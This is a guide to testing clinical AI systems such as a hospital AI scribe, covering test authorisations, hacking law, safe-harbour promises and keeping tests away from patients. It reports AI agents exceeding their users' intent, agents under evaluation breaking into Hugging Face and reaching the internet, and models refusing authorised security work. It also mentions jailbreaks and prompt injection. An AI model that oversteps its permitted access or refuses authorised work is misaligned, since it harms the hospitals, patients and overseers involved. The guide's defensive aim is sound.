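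If a party doesn't answer, the testers have to treat its systems as out of scope. The group can record these systems with its other exclusions and decide whether to accept the risk.

### What belongs in the document

Security testers call the detailed version of this document the rules of engagement. Once the parties agree to it, the team can carry out the listed activities "without the need for additional permissions", according to NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*. The rules can also permit actions that an organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into its computers.

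SP 800-115 includes a template with seven parts: introduction, logistics, communication, target systems, testing, reporting and signatures. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote it long before AI scribes existed, but NIST still lists it as final. MDIC's 2026 guide, a newer companion for makers of medical devices, includes advice on choosing a testing firm and deciding what to do about each finding. The NIST template is a good base for a hospital, but it needs additions for AI and has no clause on who owns the findings or who may publish them.

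#### Who may test what, and when

The document should name the organisations that consent and every individual tester. Without the testers' names, a ward manager can't tell whether the person presenting it is authorised.

The authorisation should then list the assets in scope, followed by a list of those out of scope, which NIST calls an exclude list. For example, a tester's account for the scribe might also open the cancer clinic's records. If nobody has written down that those records are off limits, the tester has to guess, and curious people tend to assume they are allowed to look.

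The template identifies targets by details such as network address, operating system and application. For a scribe, the authorisation also needs the version details from the scope, because without them the parties may later disagree about whether it covered a new model.

The written authorisation needs to give start and end dates and daily testing hours, with the time zone if the parties are in different places. Without an end date, security staff may mistake a real intruder for the testers after testing has finished.

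#### How they may test

NIST wants the document to state prohibitions "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". "Do not disrupt care" fails this standard because a tester may think a brief slowdown is harmless. "Do not send orders to the live pharmacy queue" is much better. A team that wants to try something outside the rules should get permission from whoever signed them, normally in writing, because testers who are short of time will otherwise improvise.

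Each tester should have a separate account, which the hospital closes when testing ends. If two testers share a login, nobody can tell which of them changed a record. Borrowing a doctor's login is worse, because the record will then show that the doctor prescribed whatever the tester typed. NIST also suggests listing the addresses of the testers' computers so that staff can tell their activity from a real attack.

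Where a test could expose sensitive personal data, NIST advises organisations to consider using a separate system with false data. The clause on patient data also has to cover accidental access to real patient records, because a conscientious tester who finds one may take screenshots as proof and so cause the privacy breach the hospital was trying to prevent.

Stop conditions also need a rule for restarting. Without one, testers may resume as soon as the screen looks normal, while a pharmacist is still checking whether an order left the test environment. If testers find signs of a real intruder, NIST recommends that they report them immediately and stop testing the affected systems while the organisation responds.

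The emergency contacts have to be people who will answer during the test, and each needs a deputy. In Iowa, a court official answered the phone in the middle of the night and confirmed that the test was genuine, but he could not speak for the county. Every party whose systems are involved should therefore have a contact.

Secrecy makes this harder. According to *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, the Iowa courts did not want local police to know about the test in advance. Warning everyone would have made the result less realistic, but the courts could have told one senior county official. Similarly, a hospital can tell the chief pharmacist but not the pharmacist on duty. For unannounced tests, NIST also wants the plan to describe how staff should handle their own reports of suspicious activity, so that nobody reports the exercise to outsiders as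 a real breach.

#### Money, findings and evidence

Outside testers may have to pay for damage they cause, and NIST suggests that lawyers consider limits on liability or an indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses). If the document doesn't address liability, a claim could bankrupt a small testing firm and might leave the hospital unable to recover anything. Testers should also ask whether they could enforce any promise to support them. Diaz complains that the Iowa Judicial Branch distanced itself from his clients after their arrest, and that legal immunity protected it from lawsuits.

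The parties have to write the clauses on ownership and publication themselves. If they haven't agreed who owns the findings, the supplier may claim they are confidential, and the hospital may hesitate to warn a neighbouring hospital that uses the same scribe. Without an agreed right to publish, testers may keep quiet about a dangerous fault for fear of a lawsuit, or present it at a conference without warning anyone first. A nondisclosure agreement, which NIST mentions as a common requirement, can permanently prevent testers from speaking about the fault if it has no exception for patient safety.

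The authorisation has often expired by the time a fix arrives, so retesting is easy to forget. The hospital then has to accept the supplier's word that the fault has gone. NIST points out that a retest can confirm a fix only if it repeats the original test exactly, so the testers need to keep the original test cases.

The last clause, on deleting evidence, is in some tension with the need to keep logs. Recordings and lists of weaknesses would help an attacker, and ordinary deletion is not enough because software can often recover the files. But NIST wants testers to log what they did and when, partly so that they can answer accusations that they broke something. Testers who delete everything on the final day can't show that they didn't cause an outage earlier in the test. The document should therefore specify what the testers destroy, what the hospital keeps and for how long.

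### A model authorisation for the scribe

The hospital's lawyers would add to the following, but the clinic's staff should be able to understand every line of the final version.

*Permission to test the AI scribe in the rheumatology clinic*

1. Parties: The hospital, the scribe's supplier and the record-system host permit the four testers named on the attached sheet to carry out this test. The supplier attaches the model provider's written consent. The cloud provider has not consented to security testing, so testers may use its servers only as an ordinary customer would.
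2. Systems: Testers may use the test copy of the scribe and the staging copies of the record and ordering systems. They may not touch the live record, the live pharmacy queue or any other hospital's data.
3. Versions: This permission covers the model, instructions and settings on the attached sheet. If any of them changes, testing pauses until everyone who signed approves a new sheet.
4. Dates: Testing runs from 1 to 12 March 2027, Monday to Friday, 9 am to 5 pm at the hospital.
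5. Methods: Testers may act out consultations, switch between invented patients during drafting and put harmless marked text in invented letters. They may not overload systems, trick staff into giving up passwords or use any other method unless everyone who signed agrees in writing.
6. Accounts: Each tester uses a separate test account. The hospital closes all four accounts on the last day.
7. Patient data: Testers use invented patients only. A tester who sees a real patient's details copies nothing and calls the hospital's contact.
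8. Stopping: Testers stop at once if a real patient's details appear, if an order leaves the staging copy or if anyone who signed asks them to. The clinical safety officer decides when they may restart, after consulting the owner of any affected system.
9. Contacts: The attached sheet gives a name, a deputy and phone numbers for each party. One of the two will answer throughout testing hours.
10. Liability: The parties will not bring claims against testers who follow these rules. The testing firm pays for damage that it causes by breaking them, up to the limit on the attached sheet.
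11. Findings: The hospital owns the report. The supplier, the record host and the model provider may use it to fix faults.
12. Publication: Testers may publish their findings from a date that the parties agree, without attack instructions. Nothing here prevents anyone from warning another hospital of a danger to patients.
13. Retesting: When the supplier reports a fix, the testers repeat the same cases under these rules, on new dates that everyone signs.
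14. Evidence: Testers securely erase recordings and screenshots 90 days after the last retest and confirm this in writing. The hospital keeps this document, the test cases, the activity log and the report.

The hospital's chief information officer signs the authorisation, along with a director of the supplier, a director of the record host and the leader of the test team. The consultant who runs the clinic does not need to sign, because she cannot authorise access to the systems. NIST suggests that testers also carry a one- or two-page summary to show anyone who challenges them.

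### When a test can't wait

Collecting these signatures could take weeks. Suppose a doctor notices a daily methotrexate order in a draft the day after the supplier updates the scribe. She could reasonably object that waiting for legal sign-off puts patients at risk.

She doesn't need their permission to protect the clinic, though. The hospital can switch off the scribe that afternoon, and its staff can review the drafts they already have. Authorisation becomes necessary when someone deliberately tries to reproduce the fault on other people's systems. The objection is stronger for a product the hospital can't easily do without, such as a sepsis alert, because switching it off could also hurt patients.

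For those cases the parties can sign a standing agreement in advance. NIST suggests that organisations prepare central templates or partly completed rules, and some security firms sell continuous testing. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, for example, sets out what the firm may do on a client's network and limits one kind of password guessing to one attempt per account per hour. A hospital's agreement could set similar limits and let the clinical safety officer start a test with a short message that names the testers, the version and the hours. Each party's contacts would receive the message before the test began.

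However, the Iowa case shows the risk of relying on old documents. A standing agreement needs an expiry date, perhaps after a year, and before each renewal someone has to check that the same organisations still own the same systems.

Even a recent agreement may not cover an urgent test, because urgent tests often follow a change to the system. If an update on Thursday moves the scribe to a different model provider and the hospital needs to test it on Friday, the old provider's consent doesn't cover the new model, and the new provider may not have given its own. The agreement should therefore require the supplier to get the new provider's consent before switching. Without that consent, the testers can still check the ordering screen and the allergy list on the staging copy, but they can't test the new model.

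## Testing without an invitation: the law and safe-harbour promises

The testers in the rheumatology clinic can show signed permission to anyone who challenges them. Most people who find a fault in a clinical AI system have no such permission. A pharmacist who tries out a publicly available health chatbot at home has no contract with the company, and the people who tested Doctronic uninvited had none either.

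Whether uninvited testers risk prosecution depends mostly on how they got in. Computer-crime laws punish people for entering a computer, or part of one, that they had no right to enter. A good motive often matters only when a prosecutor decides whether to bring the case. This approach works reasonably well for hospital servers but badly for chatbots, because the company lets anyone use them and the danger lies in their answers.

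### The United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It applies to people who access a computer "without authorization" or "exceed authorized access", which roughly means outsiders who break in and insiders who go where they shouldn't. For years, some courts read the insider part so broadly that breaking an employer's policy or a website's terms of service might have been a federal crime.

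The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to reach the information and had only misused it. A person breaks this part of the law by taking information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It added that the government's reading would have made criminals of people doing ordinary things on their computers.

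A password clearly puts a gate down, but the court did not decide whether a written rule can do so too. Many hospitals let every doctor open every patient's record and rely on a policy against opening one without a reason. A doctor who looks up her neighbour has broken the policy, and probably a privacy law, but after *Van Buren* it is doubtful that she has committed this crime.

In May 2022 the Justice Department changed its instructions to federal prosecutors. Under the policy set out in its *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, they should decline to prosecute if the evidence shows that a person carried out, and intended to carry out, good-faith security research. To qualify, the person must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn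 "primarily" to make that class of product or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner does not count as good-faith research.

"Solely" applies to why the researcher went in, and "primarily" to what she does with the findings. An academic who publishes her results should therefore be safe if she uses them mainly to get the fault fixed. It is less clear whether a consultant is safe if he goes in to find a flaw but also hopes that the hospital will hire him.

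The policy also fills some of the gap that *Van Buren* left. Prosecutors will generally not charge someone with exceeding authorised access unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person knowingly entered a forbidden one. They make a narrow exception for written rules that ban someone from particular files in all circumstances. They also won't charge someone only for breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public. The department's examples include inventing accounts on housing or job sites, which is similar to inventing a patient for a health chatbot.

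#### What the policy doesn't do

According to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, the Justice Department's policy made its long-standing informal position official. The policy is still only guidance for government lawyers and, under its last paragraph, creates no enforceable rights. A researcher who is charged despite the policy therefore can't rely on it to seek dismissal of the case. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that legal experts were still advising researchers to be careful.

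The policy also has no effect on civil liability under the Act or on state laws against unauthorised access, as the law firm Jenner & Block points out in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. The burglary charges that an Iowa county brought against the two Coalfire testers show how much state law can matter.

Civil liability is a particular worry in healthcare. Someone who sues under the Act usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. But the Act also allows a suit if the conduct interfered, or could have interfered, with a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A hospital might therefore be able to sue over a careless test that cost it almost nothing.

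The policy still appears to be in force. In January 2026, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company through which organisations invite outsiders to report flaws, described it as something researchers currently rely on, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The department has archived its 2022 press release, but that doesn't repeal the policy. A new attorney general could withdraw the policy without Congress's approval, so anyone who plans to rely on it should read the current Justice Manual first.

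### The United Kingdom

British law is stricter on paper. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so typing a guessed password into a hospital's login page can be enough. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor the consent of someone who does.

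That definition leaves out motive. The CyberUp Campaign's *Protecting legitimate cyber security activity* (2021) calls this a "binary" way of separating legal from illegal conduct, and argues that some useful research has to happen without clear permission. The campaign represents people who would benefit from a change in the law, but its description of the current law is fair. A researcher who wants to warn a hospital can commit the same offence as a thief who wants its records, and has to hope prosecutors decide that a trial would not be in the public interest.

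#### The reform that the government has promised

In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence, which is a defence written into law that a defendant could use in court. MPs withdrew two amendments on the subject in February 2026 after ministers reassured them, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. In May the King's Speech added reform of the Act to the government's programme, although The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that no draft was available.

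A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cited people who knew what was in the proposals and reported that the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. They would also have to be British nationals, hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council and do the testing themselves. About 300 people held that accreditation, roughly 0.4% of those working in the field.

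The government's reported reason is that a broad defence could give criminals legal cover. This concern is reasonable, because a ransomware gang member caught inside a hospital's network before sending the ransom note could claim he was only looking for weaknesses.

Critics reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. They also think the duty to stop would make reports nearly worthless, because system owners usually want proof that a flaw is real before they act. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objects to tying protection to qualifications because this would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

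The critics have the better argument on accreditation. Foreign experience is only modest evidence, since governments rarely admit that their laws have failed. But a defence could depend on conduct rather than accreditation, with conditions such as reporting the flaw promptly and taking no data, which a ransomware gang would find very hard to meet. The duty to stop is easier to defend for hospitals than for most organisations, because confirming a flaw on a live server can interrupt care.

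The National Security Bill, which is supposed to carry the reform, still hasn't appeared. On 3 December 2026, Martin (2026) described it as "forthcoming" in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. (The *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*, which is already law, is a different measure.) Six days later the government launched a National Cyber Action Plan, which promises a statutory defence so that "cyber security companies" can test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026).

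Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan does not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply, so it is unclear whether the limits reported in May still stand. The phrase "cyber security companies" suggests that a pharmacist or a university researcher working alone may not qualify. Until Parliament changes the law, the 1990 rules apply to everyone.

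### Portugal's alternative

Portugal has done roughly what the British critics want. Decree-Law 125/2025, from December 2025, added an article to the country's cybercrime law that exempts some security research from punishment. Researchers don't need a particular qualification, but they have to meet a long list of conditions:

- Their only aim is to find vulnerabilities that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them.
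- They seek no financial gain beyond their normal professional pay.
- They do no more than is needed to find the flaw, and they don't disrupt the service or change or delete data.
- They don't use certain methods at all, including phishing, password theft, malware and attacks that overload a system.
- They report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and to the national cybersecurity centre.
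- They keep any data they obtained confidential and delete it within ten days of the fix.

The report to the national centre creates a dated official record, which would help an honest researcher later and which a criminal would not want. A duty to involve the authorities also makes it harder for a hospital to suppress an embarrassing report.

The Portuguese law has its own gaps. It protects researchers from criminal punishment, but a company can still close their accounts. Researchers also lose the exemption if they improperly handle personal data, which is a serious restriction when nearly everything on the server is a medical record. The article applies to vulnerabilities, which the EU directive implemented by the decree-law defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to an honest patient has no such weakness, at least not in that conversation.

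### Why AI safety testing fits these laws badly

Suppose a man tells a health chatbot that is open to the public that he has chest pain, and it advises him to rest. He has used the chatbot in the normal way, as the company intended. If he was really a researcher with an invented medical history, he may have broken a term of use that forbids false information or testing, but he still used only the access the company gives everyone.

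So a researcher can breach a company's terms without his access counting as unauthorised. The company may close his account or sue him for breach of contract, while federal prosecutors have no case under the Justice Department's policy. But once he has received and understood an unambiguous written withdrawal of permission, prosecutors will treat any later access as unauthorised under that policy. Opening a new account under another name after such a letter is therefore much riskier than opening the first one.

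The other problem is that good-faith rules protect people who look for security flaws, and bad medical advice may not count as one. Prompt injection clearly fits the definition because an attacker can use it, but the advice to rest does not. Other cases are debatable, such as when a user gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules and it then recommends a lethal dose. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Her company had asked the department for clearer guidance on AI.

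A researcher who only asks the chatbot questions has permission to use it and doesn't need an excuse. This gap therefore matters mainly when she goes beyond ordinary use, say by getting round a question limit so that she can measure how often a rare failure happens. A security researcher who did this could point to the 2022 policy. Someone who wanted to know how often the chatbot misses heart attacks could be less sure of protection, even though her work might do more for patients.

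It is also unclear whether a model's refusal counts as a gate in the *Van Buren* sense. The company built the refusal as a deliberate barrier, but it usually controls what the model will write and does not separate one part of a computer from another. The argument that a crime occurred is much stronger if the researcher gets past the refusal and receives another patient's file.

#### The copyright exemption that failed

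Copyright law creates a separate risk in the United States. Section 1201 of the copyright statute bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research, and the Justice Department took its definition of such research from the Copyright Office's 2021 recommendation on that exemption.

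In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and some wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The Librarian refused after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' main obstacle was companies' control over their own platforms, including the power to suspend accounts, rather than section 1201. A copyright exemption would not have changed that. The Office accepted that the research was important but thought Congress or other agencies were better placed to deal with the issue.

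Despite the refusal, researchers don't need an exemption to type questions into a chatbot if doing so doesn't bypass a technical measure. But the Office did not declare every method lawful, and a researcher who bypasses a login or extracts the model's software is in a weaker position. The next set of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Promises from companies

If the main obstacle is the company's power over its own platform, the company can remove that obstacle, usually by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy. This is a public page that explains what outsiders may test, how they should behave and where to send reports. It works as a standing permission that can cover anyone who follows the policy for as long as it stays up, whereas the clinic's authorisation covered four named testers for two weeks in March.

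The wording of a safe-harbour promise matters as much as a contract's. Some disclosure pages explain only how to report a flaw and give no permission to look for one. A medical device maker, for example, can meet its duty under US law to handle reported flaws without inviting anyone to test.

Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop describes it, is more practical than the British proposal, under which a researcher would have to stop before confirming a vulnerability. It covers testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and lets researchers take the steps "minimally required to reasonably prove" that one exists. They may not delete or take data. Anthropic also asks researchers to notify it before disclosing a flaw, and says it only wants to coordinate the timing. OpenAI vets a network of outside testers and assigns them to projects. This gives the testers clear permission, but it also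 lets the company decide who tests what.

#### Longpre and colleagues' proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies' terms and account suspensions discourage independent safety research, and that companies' own access programmes can favour researchers they like. They asked companies for two broader commitments.

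The paper proposes two safe harbours, one legal and one technical. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. The technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts. This is harder to arrange, because abuse-detection software can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks about fatal overdoses from someone who wants to cause one. The paper suggests that companies could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, review researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal to people whose accounts they suspend.

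Advance review has a problem similar to that of British accreditation. A professor can probably get her university to vouch for her, but a night-shift nurse who has noticed something odd may not know whom to ask. Both can appeal, but only after a suspension, which may already have ruined a study that depends on asking the same questions every day for a month. A company that is serious about safe harbour would need to offer both advance review and appeals.

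Another objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. This is not much of a problem for the legal promise, because the company can look at what the person did before deciding whether the promise applies. The technical promise is easier to abuse, because a criminal whose account stays open during a long review can keep querying the model.

#### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) turned a similar idea into a product in January 2026, when it announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that organisations can adopt. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also agree to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

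The framework improves on the Justice Department's policy because it is meant for AI testing that doesn't fit the usual idea of a vulnerability. CyberScoop reports that this includes research on safety and unexpected behaviour, so testing whether a chatbot gives bad advice on chest pain is more likely to be covered.

But the framework is voluntary and binds only the organisations that adopt it, and only for AI systems they own or control. These organisations promise to support a researcher against other people's claims, which would help if the scribe's supplier had adopted the framework and the model provider sued. However, a researcher should find out whether "support" means paying for a lawyer or just writing a letter on the researcher's behalf.

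HackerOne also has a commercial interest. It offers the framework to its customers, who can show a banner on their HackerOne profiles, and it sells AI red-teaming and other testing services. Its executives say that legal uncertainty slows down AI testing, a problem the company earns money from solving. They may well be right, but the announcement gives no figures on how many researchers have stayed away or how many organisations have adopted the promises. A hospital could publish similar promises on its own website without becoming a customer.

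### When an AI agent does the testing

All these rules are written as if a person does the testing. Security teams now give some of the work to AI agents, and an agent may go further than its user intended. For example, a researcher might tell an agent to check the login page of a patient portal and later find that it has logged in.

Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that it may be unclear under existing law who is responsible when an agent carries out the break-in. The Justice Department's policy would probably help the researcher at lunch, since prosecutors must be ready to prove that she knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. It would help her less the second time, when she knew what the agent tended to do. The Record's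 sources said that Britain's proposals did not deal with AI agents at all, and a rule requiring accredited people to test personally could exclude agents.

New AI laws may affect testers less directly. Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, examined ten bills from seven US states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour. The bills require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks.

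Disclose.io expects developers to respond to the bills by making their models refuse more requests that look like hacking, even from people with permission. It presents this as an inference, and notes that models were already refusing such requests before the bills. If it is right, the AI model a tester uses for her work might not help her examine a hospital's test system, even if she has signed authorisation. Connecticut's law partly addresses this by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond it, which excludes authorised tests. However, the law does not stop developers from refusing to help with them.

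### Three cases

#### Questioning a public health chatbot

A researcher opens a free account, invents a 67-year-old patient who takes a blood thinner, and asks 200 questions about headaches and falls, although the terms of service forbid false information.

In the United States she is unlikely to face federal charges, because the company lets anyone register and she has used only what other users can access. She could realistically lose her account, and the company could sue her for breach of contract. In Britain she can argue that the company consented to her access by opening the chatbot to the public, but that consent has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent his former employer millions of emails, the High Court held that a company with an email address agrees to receive messages but not a flood intended to disrupt its system. Two hundred questions over an afternoon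 are nothing like such a flood, though an automated script that slows the service for real patients might be.

She should check whether the company has a disclosure policy or has adopted a safe harbour, keep a record of her questions and the chatbot's answers, and stop if the company tells her to. She should be more careful if the chatbot can take actions as well as answer questions, because an invented patient's request for a prescription renewal could end up in a real pharmacist's queue.

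#### Probing a hospital's server

A security consultant notices that a hospital's AI triage tool runs on a server that anyone can find on the internet. He scans it, sees that the software is out of date, and tests whether he can exploit a known weakness. He has no contract with the hospital, which has no disclosure policy.

The last step, trying to confirm the flaw, carries the most legal risk. In the United States he has tried to enter a computer without permission, and if he gets in, he has to rely on the prosecutor's view of his good faith. The policy also directs prosecutors to consider how sensitive the system is, the effect on public health and safety, and any risk of bodily harm, all of which look worse for a hospital than for a shop. The hospital can sue him whatever the prosecutor decides. In Britain he has probably broken section 1 even if the attempt failed. The defence reported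 in May 2026 might have covered the scan if he were one of the 300, but not the attempt to confirm the flaw.

Portuguese law would treat him better if he did only what was needed to establish the flaw, kept the tool running and reported at once. In any of the three countries, he could have stopped after the scan, told the hospital which version it was running and offered to test further with permission. The hospital can check the version number in a few minutes, so in this case it does not need his proof.

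#### Opening a stranger's record

A patient logs in to her hospital's portal to read an AI-written summary. She notices her patient number in the web address, changes one digit, and sees a stranger's HIV result.

The Justice Department's policy gives almost this example of conduct that prosecutors may still charge: someone allowed to use only her own account on a shared service opens another person's. The department notes that the technology often "permits" illegal access and that a barrier counts even if it fails, so she could not rely on the website having let her in. She could still argue good faith if she was checking for a flaw, closed the page and told the hospital. That argument weakens with each further record she opens, because one is enough to show the flaw and each one exposes another patient.

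The 2022 policy also covers only the computer-crime statute. US health privacy law has its own criminal penalties for knowingly obtaining someone's medical information without authorisation. In Britain she may have broken both the Computer Misuse Act and the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. The Data Protection Act has a public-interest defence but the Computer Misuse Act does not, so she might have a good defence only to the data protection charge.

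The same rules would matter if she had used a chatbot on the portal. If she asks about her own results and it shows her the stranger's, she has done nothing wrong, because she did not seek the record or know it would appear. If she then rewords the question to see whose record comes up next, she is in much the same position as the woman changing digits. To test for this fault without exposing anyone, she could get written consent from a friend with an account and try to reach only that friend's record. This protects the friend's privacy, but the hospital still controls the portal and has not agreed to the test.

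## Keeping a test away from patients, live records and outside systems

A fully authorised test can still hurt someone. The rheumatology clinic's authorisation bars testers from the live record and pharmacy queue, but one wrong setting in the staging copy could still send an order to the pharmacy.

### How a permitted test can hurt someone

Most of the danger comes from test material that looks real to people or software outside the test:

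- A false note enters a real chart. An actor mentions an invented penicillin allergy, the scribe saves the draft to the wrong record, and two years later a doctor avoids the best antibiotic for a woman with pneumonia.
- A test order reaches a pharmacy. The pharmacist may dispense it to a real patient with the same name, or spend half an hour trying to phone someone who doesn't exist.
- A system slows down during care. Testers run several hundred consultations through the scribe in an hour, and doctors in the emergency department wait a minute for each chart to open because the two systems share a server.
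- Staff act on a staged alert. A nurse hurries to an empty bed because of a false sepsis warning and leaves a patient who needed her.
- Patient data leak into test logs. A tester's screenshot shows the clinic's real appointment list in the background, and the picture goes into a report that three companies read.

The false allergy may be the hardest of these to correct, because nothing goes wrong at the time, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

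### Setting up the barriers

The staging environment provides most of the separation between a test and live systems, so it should be tested too. IT departments often build one by copying the live system, and the copy can keep the live addresses of the pharmacy, the laboratory and the service that texts patients. Before the first session, an engineer can send one harmless order from the staging copy while a pharmacist watches the live pharmacy queue. If the order appears there, the pharmacist cancels it and the engineer corrects the address.

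The testers then fill the copy with invented patients. An invented name can easily belong to a real person, so someone should check each name and date of birth against the hospital's patient index. The NHS reserves patient numbers beginning with 999 for testing. A 999 number is a better label for a test patient than a surname such as "Testpatient", because the scribe's model may write a different draft when the name is obviously fictional.

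Each tester's account should carry a visible label and open only the staging copy. It should also expire automatically on the last day of the test, because people forget to close accounts by hand. In *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, Brinsa (2026) describes a similar lapse outside testing. In September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital through the calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. The note-taker got in without any hacking because no one had removed the doctor from the invitation.

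Next, the network team blocks every connection out of the staging environment except those the test needs. The scribe probably needs only the connection to the model provider. The block still works when a tester is tired or has misread the scope. However, it does not filter what passes through the permitted connection, so if a tester pastes a real patient's letter into a prompt, the provider will receive it.

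### Who can stop the test, and when

Someone with clinical knowledge must be able to stop the test without asking permission. A tester may notice only that a server is slow, while the nurse in charge knows a ward is waiting for a blood result. In the rheumatology clinic, this is the clinical safety officer's job. She and her deputy should know who can physically cut the connection and practise cutting it once before testing starts.

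Agreeing on stop conditions in advance spares staff from judging a confusing event under pressure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to suspicious activity by AI agents under test. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The following month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The staff may have made a reasonable decision with the information they had, but they wouldn't have had to make it under a rule that unexplained network activity always ends a run.

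For the scribe, the stop conditions might look like this:

| Stop condition | What the testers do at once | What has to happen before they restart |
|---|---|---|
| A real patient's details appear | Close the screen, copy nothing and call the hospital's contact | The privacy officer assesses the exposure, and IT finds out how the details got in |
| An order or message leaves the staging copy | Cut the connection and phone whoever may have received it | The recipient confirms that nobody will act on it, and IT closes the route |
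| A live system slows down | Stop all test traffic | IT finds the cause, even if it turns out to be unrelated |
| Signs of a real intruder | Stop and keep the logs | The hospital's security team finishes its response |
| Neither the safety officer nor her deputy answers | Pause | One of them calls back |
| An AI tester contacts a system that isn't on its list | End the run and cut its network access | A person reads the full log of the run |

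Nobody who stops a test should have to show that stopping was necessary. When a nurse halts a test over what turns out to be an ordinary printer fault, the clinic loses an afternoon, but if her manager complains, she may hesitate to halt a test the next time.

The hospital also needs a plan for continuing care if the test breaks something. In the clinic, doctors would type their own notes and phone urgent orders to the pharmacy. Staff should try this for an hour before anyone relies on it, because a clinic that has used an AI scribe for a year may have no paper forms left, and its newest doctors may never have written a clinic note without the scribe.

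### Cleaning up and proving it

From the first day, testers keep a list of every patient, note, order and account they create, because clean-up depends on it. Afterwards, they remove each item from the staging copy and tick it off. If something has reached the live record, staff usually can't delete it, because a medical record has to keep its history. Instead, they mark the entry as an error and trace any system that has copied it.

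Someone who didn't run the test should check that the clean-up worked by searching the live record, the pharmacy queue and the message logs for every test patient, then sign and date the result. Any backup that contains test patients should have a note saying so, because restoring it later could return them to the live record.

One search may not find every case in which a test reached live records or outside systems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A hospital has far less to search, but it can still run two searches that would miss different things, such as one by patient number and another by the testers'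 accounts and dates.

Some copies of the test data may be in software the IT department doesn't know about. Brinsa cites a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders by Imprivata, which sells login security to hospitals. In it, 72% reported that AI tools or agents were at least occasionally in use without formal IT approval. An unapproved tool that summarises charts could keep a false allergy after staff have corrected the chart.

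### When a live test is justified

A staging environment won't show, for example, whether a sepsis alert reaches a nurse's phone in the old wing, where the signal is poor, or whether the real pharmacy queue keeps up on a Monday morning.

Hospitals can sometimes avoid a full live test by running the AI silently. The software receives real data, but only the test team sees its output, so no clinician can act on a mistake. This still exposes patient data to the test team. The hospital must also decide beforehand what a reviewer should do if the AI correctly detects a danger that the patient's doctors have missed, because the reviewer can't withhold that information to protect the experiment.

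A live test is justified when neither method can answer a question that matters for safety, and when the hospital can undo everything the test does before it affects a patient's care. One labelled alert for one invented patient may meet both conditions, but a deliberately wrong dose in a real patient's chart never does, because the hospital can undo it only if somebody notices in time.

A live test needs approval from more people than a staging test. The medical director should agree to the clinical risk, and the manager of every affected department should agree to the date. The nurse in charge should also be able to refuse on the day, because managers can't know in advance who will be off sick. Testing mid-morning with an extra nurse on duty may be safer than testing at night. Security testers often prefer night because fewer people use the system, but that is also when the hospital has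 the fewest staff to run the fallback plan.

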